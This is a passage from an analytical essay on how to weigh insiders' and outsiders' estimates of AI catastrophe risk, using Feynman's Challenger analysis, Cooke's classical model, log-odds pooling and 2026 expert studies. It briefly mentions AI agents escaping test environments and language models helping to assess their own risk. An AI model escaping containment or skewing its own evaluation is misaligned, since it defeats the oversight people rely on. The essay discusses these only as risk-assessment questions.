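Amodei fits the certainty trough better than he fits the other two cases, because the trough concerns confidence, not optimism. An executive who is sure that powerful AI will arrive by 2027 is as confident in the technology as one who is sure it will be safe. On this account, company leaders predict early dates because they are distant from the models' daily failures, though their need to raise money would also explain the predictions.

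### Why the comparison is weak for catastrophe

Feynman could show that the managers were wrong because he had data. Besides the 2,900 rocket flights, he had 250,000 seconds of engine operation with about 16 serious failures, 13 of them in the first half of that time. He guessed that at least one more surprise would occur in the next 250,000 seconds. Each mission ran an engine for about 500 seconds, so he put the risk at 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Toxicologists had standard animal tests, even if they disagreed about what the results meant for people. There is no failure record or agreed test for an AI catastrophe.

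AI has had near-failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and Feynman's warning against taking comfort from them applies to AI companies too. But everyone at NASA knew what would happen if a seal burned through, whereas people who study AI disagree about whether an agent that escapes a test environment is an early stage of a catastrophe or an ordinary security problem. They can therefore examine the same incident and still disagree as much as before.

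Shuttle engineers watched one design fly for years, but AI companies replace their models within months, so experience with one model may be a poor guide to the next. The engineers also had to judge only whether a machine would break, so their success is a better reason to listen to AI researchers about whether a safeguard will fail than about the odds of extinction.

### The warnings that history forgets

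The Challenger launch is a well-known case in which engineers objected and were right. Judging how much weight such objections deserve also requires counting the ones made before safe flights. Suppose engineers object to 100 out of 1,000 launches, and five of those 100 fail, compared with nine of the other 900. A launch they object to is then five times as likely to fail as one they don't, so their objections are useful, even though 95 of the 100 are followed by safe flights. Someone who read only accident reports would miss those 95.

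Insiders' reassurances have the opposite problem, because people forget the ones that turn out to be correct. An exception is the reassurance about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. In 2008 two men sued in an American court to stop it from starting, fearing that it could create a black hole or something else that would destroy the Earth. Physicists at CERN, the laboratory that built it, replied that it was safe. They had an obvious interest in saying so, since they had spent many years and billions of dollars on it. The collider has been colliding particles since 2009 without harming anyone outside it.

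The collider's safe operation is weak evidence of who reasoned better, but the physicists' argument is stronger evidence. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies for billions of years with more energy than the collider can produce, and those bodies are still there. Any physicist could check this without access to CERN, so outsiders did not have to judge the staff's honesty or their stake in the project. There is no comparable natural record for machines more capable than people, so an AI company that wants outsiders to believe its reassurances has to let them examine its own experiments.

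## How weights could be set

Outsiders who can't check an argument themselves have to decide how much each person's estimate should count. One widely used statistical method for combining estimates tests the experts first and weights them by their results. Most of the evidence for this method comes from subjects such as food safety and volcanoes, where the answers eventually become known.

### Two ways to average

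Suppose insiders put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent and outsiders put it at 1 percent. The simplest way to pool the two is a weighted average of the probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the pool is 5.5 percent.

The other common rule averages log-odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The pool is then

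ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ)).

With equal weights, estimates of 10 and 1 percent now combine to 3.2 percent. On this scale, the step from 10 to 1 percent is about as large as the step from 1 to 0.1 percent. This suits small risks, because people's estimates of them differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

Averaging log-odds also gives the same result whether the policymaker combines the estimates before or after accounting for new evidence. Suppose everyone learns of an incident that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. The insiders should move from 10 to 53 percent and the outsiders from 1 to 9 percent. Averaging log-odds gives 25 percent in either order. Averaging the probabilities gives 31 percent if people update first and 37 percent if she combines the estimates first.

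The drawback of pooling log-odds is that extreme answers have great influence. If the outsiders had said 0.001 percent instead of 1 percent, the average of the probabilities would fall only from 5.5 to 5.0 percent, but the log-odds pool would fall from 3.2 to 0.1 percent. If even one person answered exactly zero, the pool would be zero.

The rule for combining estimates can matter as much as the weights. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimates of extinction from AI were 3 percent for AI specialists and 0.38 percent for superforecasters. Arithmetic averaging gives 1.7 percent with equal weights and 2.3 percent if the specialists count three times as much. Geometric averaging gives 1.1 and 1.8 percent.

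### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model in the 1980s. Governments and international bodies have since used it to assess nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

The analyst asks the experts two sets of questions. The target questions are those that data cannot answer. The test questions come from the same field, and the analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. In a study of food-borne illness, for example, one test question was how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016 (the answer was 200).

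For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that should have a 90 percent chance of containing the answer. The analyst then calculates two scores:

- The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. An expert whose ranges miss seven answers out of ten scores about 1 in 110,000.
- The informativeness score rises as the ranges get narrower. Halving their width roughly doubles it.

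Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cutoff. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the pool the best overall score, then uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the target questions.

Suppose Carla's ranges miss one answer out of ten. A perfectly calibrated expert would miss at least one 65 percent of the time, so she scores 0.65. David's ranges are half as wide, but they miss four answers, which would happen to a calibrated expert only 1.3 percent of the time. The products are 0.65 × 1 for Carla and 0.013 × 2 for David, so she gets 96 percent of the weight. With a cutoff of 0.05, she would get all of it. (The full method also checks how often the answers fall above and below the medians.)

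The weights in real panels can be just as lopsided. *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients* describes nine participants who answered 14 test questions before estimating how many frail patients would die within 30 days. Two surgical residents, doctors still in training, together received 93 percent of the weight. Their estimates of the death rate were lower than the panel's average.

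Most experts do badly on such tests. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Familiarity with a subject does seem to help. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better than their students on both measures when the questions were technical.

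### Do tested weights beat equal weights?

Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of the 45 studies in an early comparison. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* points out that this comparison judged the weights on the same questions, and by the same formula, used to set them.

A fairer comparison sets the weights on some test questions and judges them on others. The decision analyst Robert Clemen did this by leaving out one question at a time, and found Cooke's weights ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which chance could easily explain. Other researchers who extended his method found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none across 40. Cooke considers the method unfair to his weights, because leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who answered it worst.

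In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) instead used 80 percent of the questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 newer studies. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) extended the count to 42 of 49. This result is very unlikely to be due to chance, though Cooke is an author of both papers.

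Those wins are on a score that multiplies calibration by informativeness. On calibration alone, equal weights did better, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Cooke and his co-authors consider this a modest loss, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, and they argue that the narrower ranges more than make up for it. That may be a good trade for a food-safety agency, but a policymaker worried about catastrophe has more to fear from a range that is too narrow than from one that is too wide.

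The same data suggest that much of the benefit comes simply from asking experts for ranges. Forty-eight experts answered the *Salmonella* question, and the average of their medians was 533. The true answer was 200, and averaging the experts' whole distributions gave a median close to that, even with equal weights. Across all 49 studies, errors from averaging the medians were typically 1.46 times as large as errors from averaging distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as with performance weights. Performance weights therefore reduced the error by only about 12 percent compared with equal weights.

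Another objection is that a high score may just be luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel. If scores were luck, the gap between the best and worst members should have been about the same in the shuffled panels as in the real ones, but it was much larger in the real ones. Skill therefore carried over from one question to another, at least within the same subject and test.

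The small number of test questions remains a problem. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Most studies use between 7 and 17 questions. That is enough to identify someone whose ranges miss the true value seven times in ten, but too few to rank two reasonably good experts. Short tests therefore give better grounds for excluding the worst forecasters than for giving one person most of the weight.

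### What a shared bias does to the weights

Without test results, a policymaker can still work out what she would have to believe about insiders' errors to justify a given weight. The error sizes in the following example are invented.

Insiders say 10 percent, which is −2.20 in log-odds, and outsiders say 1 percent, which is −4.60. Suppose both groups' errors are independent, with a variance of 1 for the insiders and 4 for the outsiders. In other words, the insiders' odds are typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7, and the outsiders' by a factor of about 7.4. The best weights are inversely proportional to the variances, so the insiders get

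(1/1) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8.

The pool is 0.8 × (−2.20) + 0.2 × (−4.60) = −2.68, or about 6.4 percent.

Now suppose the insiders also share a bias of size 2 on the same scale, in an unknown direction. They might exaggerate the danger because fear of AI drew them into the field, or play it down because they own shares. The bias adds its square to their mean squared error, which becomes 1 + 2² = 5. Their weight falls to (1/5) / (1/5 + 1/4) = 0.44, and the pooled estimate falls to about 2.8 percent.

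Outsiders can share a bias too, as the superforecasters' low forecasts of AI progress in the 2022 tournament suggest. The last row of the table gives both groups a possible bias of size 2.

| Assumption | Insiders' weight | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors only | 0.80 | 6.4% |
| Insiders may share a bias | 0.44 | 2.8% |
| Both groups may share a bias | 0.62 | 4.2% |

If the policymaker knew which way the insiders were biased, she could correct for it and restore their weight of 0.8. The pooled estimate would then be about 1.4 percent if they were exaggerating the danger and 25 percent if they were playing it down. Learning the direction would therefore help her much more than fine-tuning the weights.

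### A thousand people who think alike

Asking more insiders would not remove a bias they share. Suppose each of n people makes errors with the same variance, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people. If r is 0.3, a thousand people are worth 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3. Ten people are already worth 2.7, so the other 990 add almost nothing. By contrast, ten people whose errors have a correlation of only 0.05 are worth 6.9, twice as much as the thousand.

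A correlation of 0.3 is only illustrative, but the formula quantifies Goldman's warning against counting experts who follow one another, whether they are worried or sceptical. A policymaker who can conduct only ten interviews should choose people with different training, employers and sources of information.

Test questions can also be correlated, as the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament were. Forty questions whose results have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent ones. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction to Cooke's scores for this kind of dependence.

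### Finding test questions for a catastrophe

Cooke's model works only if the test questions resemble the target question. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* describes them as "closely related to the variables of interest". Estimating how many beef samples are contaminated is a reasonable test for someone who will estimate how people catch *Salmonella*, but it is much less clear what would test someone's ability to estimate the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity.

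Benchmark forecasts are the obvious basis for weights, because they are plentiful and easy to score within a year. But they mostly test knowledge of how fast models improve, which is only part of what determines the risk. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had no clear link to beliefs about AI risk, so weighting by accuracy might not move the pooled estimate in any predictable direction. Benchmark forecasts also can't show whether a person can tell a risk of 1 in 100 from a risk of 1 in 10,000, although her range for next year's test score does show whether she is overconfident about quantities.

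In their April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues warn that someone may be well calibrated on whether a model will pass 90 percent on a known benchmark but badly calibrated on when AI will reach human level. They also find no empirical basis for weighting subject knowledge against forecasting skill, though the only source they cite for this is the 2015 book *Superforecasting*. The finding seems to hold for catastrophe as well as for AGI. It means that nobody knows whether subject experts or skilled forecasters deserve more weight, but it doesn't show that they deserve equal weight.

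Better test questions would cover other parts of the path to a disaster. Forecasters could predict how many AI agents will escape their test environments next year, how many beginners will succeed in the next laboratory trial, or how soon a government will act after a serious incident. An engineer might earn a high weight on the first question and a low one on the last. Forecasters' records would still be little evidence of how well they predict events more extreme than any in the test.

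### How two 2026 projects chose their experts

When researchers can't test people's judgment about catastrophe, they usually select them by credentials. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries.

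Participants needed either two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI research lab, a government AI agency or a policy think tank, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team emailed people from its own database, approached professional contacts, asked participants to nominate colleagues, and let people nominate themselves. Participants then chose which of 24 risks they knew well enough to rate, and the study reports the average answer for each risk. An engineer at an AI lab and a policy analyst at a think tank therefore counted equally if they rated the same risk.

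The average estimated probability of a catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities within five years was 21.5 percent, assuming companies and governments took no new precautions. "Catastrophe" here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so the figure is not comparable with estimates of extinction.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts are risk specialists without a record of accurate forecasts, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. They chose specialists because distinguishing 24 technical risks takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. This reason supports the ranking of the risks more than the probabilities, because exaggerating every risk equally would not change their order. But a different group of 34 to 163 people rated each risk, so the ranking could still be wrong if some groups exaggerated more than others.

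Specialists may sometimes be less worried about a risk than their colleagues are. People's overreliance on AI ranked twentieth for severity among those who claimed expertise in it, but eighth when all the experts named their three greatest concerns. This is only weak evidence, because the two questions differ.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance discussed who should supply the probabilities for risk models of AI-enabled attacks. They considered specialists in the threatened field the most valid source, but noted that few such specialists also understand how AI is developing. Some thought superforecasters could match specialists on certain estimates. The participants did not settle whether a superforecaster can judge how much an AI model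 helps with one step of a cyberattack.

Another proposal was to have language models play the part of experts, which would be cheap. The worry is that the systems being assessed would be helping to assess themselves. The workshop did not settle on a way to validate anyone's estimates, because the disasters they concern have not happened. It suggested checking parts of a risk model separately, for example by comparing the model's assumption about how much AI helps novices with the result of a randomized trial.

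### Three policies

A policymaker could give everyone equal weight, set weights by test performance, or ask insiders for their evidence and leave the probabilities to others.

| Policy | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | A fair choice of participants | Large groups with shared errors dominate |
| Weights by test performance | Many scorable questions close to the target | Skill on the test may not carry over |
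| Insiders as sources of evidence | Disclosure, and judges able to interpret it | Companies may withhold or select the evidence |

Equal weights are easy to apply and hard to manipulate once the panel is chosen, so disputes shift to who is on it. If 90 insiders put the risk at 10 percent and 10 outsiders put it at 1 percent, the average is 9.1 percent, but giving each group half the weight lowers it to 5.5 percent. Equal weights also give poor judges as much influence as good ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested pooling rules on language models instead of people, and found that equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong but became fragile once unreliable ones were added.

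Test-based weights favor insiders only to the extent that their knowledge improves their scores, so nobody has to argue about job titles. They make most sense for forecasts of what models will do in the next year or two, where new test questions resolve every month. For forecasts of extinction by 2100, a policymaker could reasonably use a test to exclude wildly overconfident people, but would have little reason to rank the rest by their scores.

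The third policy separates what insiders have seen from what they conclude. An AI company would supply incident logs, results from unreleased models and records of failed safeguards. A mixed panel of specialists and forecasters would then judge what that evidence implies, and Goldman's criteria could help a policymaker choose the panel. Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe favoured a similar division of labour, in which developers produce the first version of a risk model and outside evaluators challenge it with independent information. They also wanted legal protection for companies that disclose a danger in good faith, since a company that expects to be sued has a reason not to disclose it.

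This policy avoids counting the same evidence twice, but it fails when the evidence is too sensitive to share or when an engineer's concern comes from months of working with a model and she can't point to any single result.

A policymaker could partly get around that by asking the insider how much her private information changed her mind. Suppose an employee says 10 percent now and would have said 8 percent before joining the company. What she learned multiplied her odds by about 1.3, so an outsider at 1 percent who trusted her judgement of that evidence should move to about 1.3 percent. If she had started at 2 percent, her odds would have risen by a factor of 5.4, and the outsider should move to about 5 percent. People remember their old opinions badly, so companies would have to record employees' estimates when they join and ask again each year.
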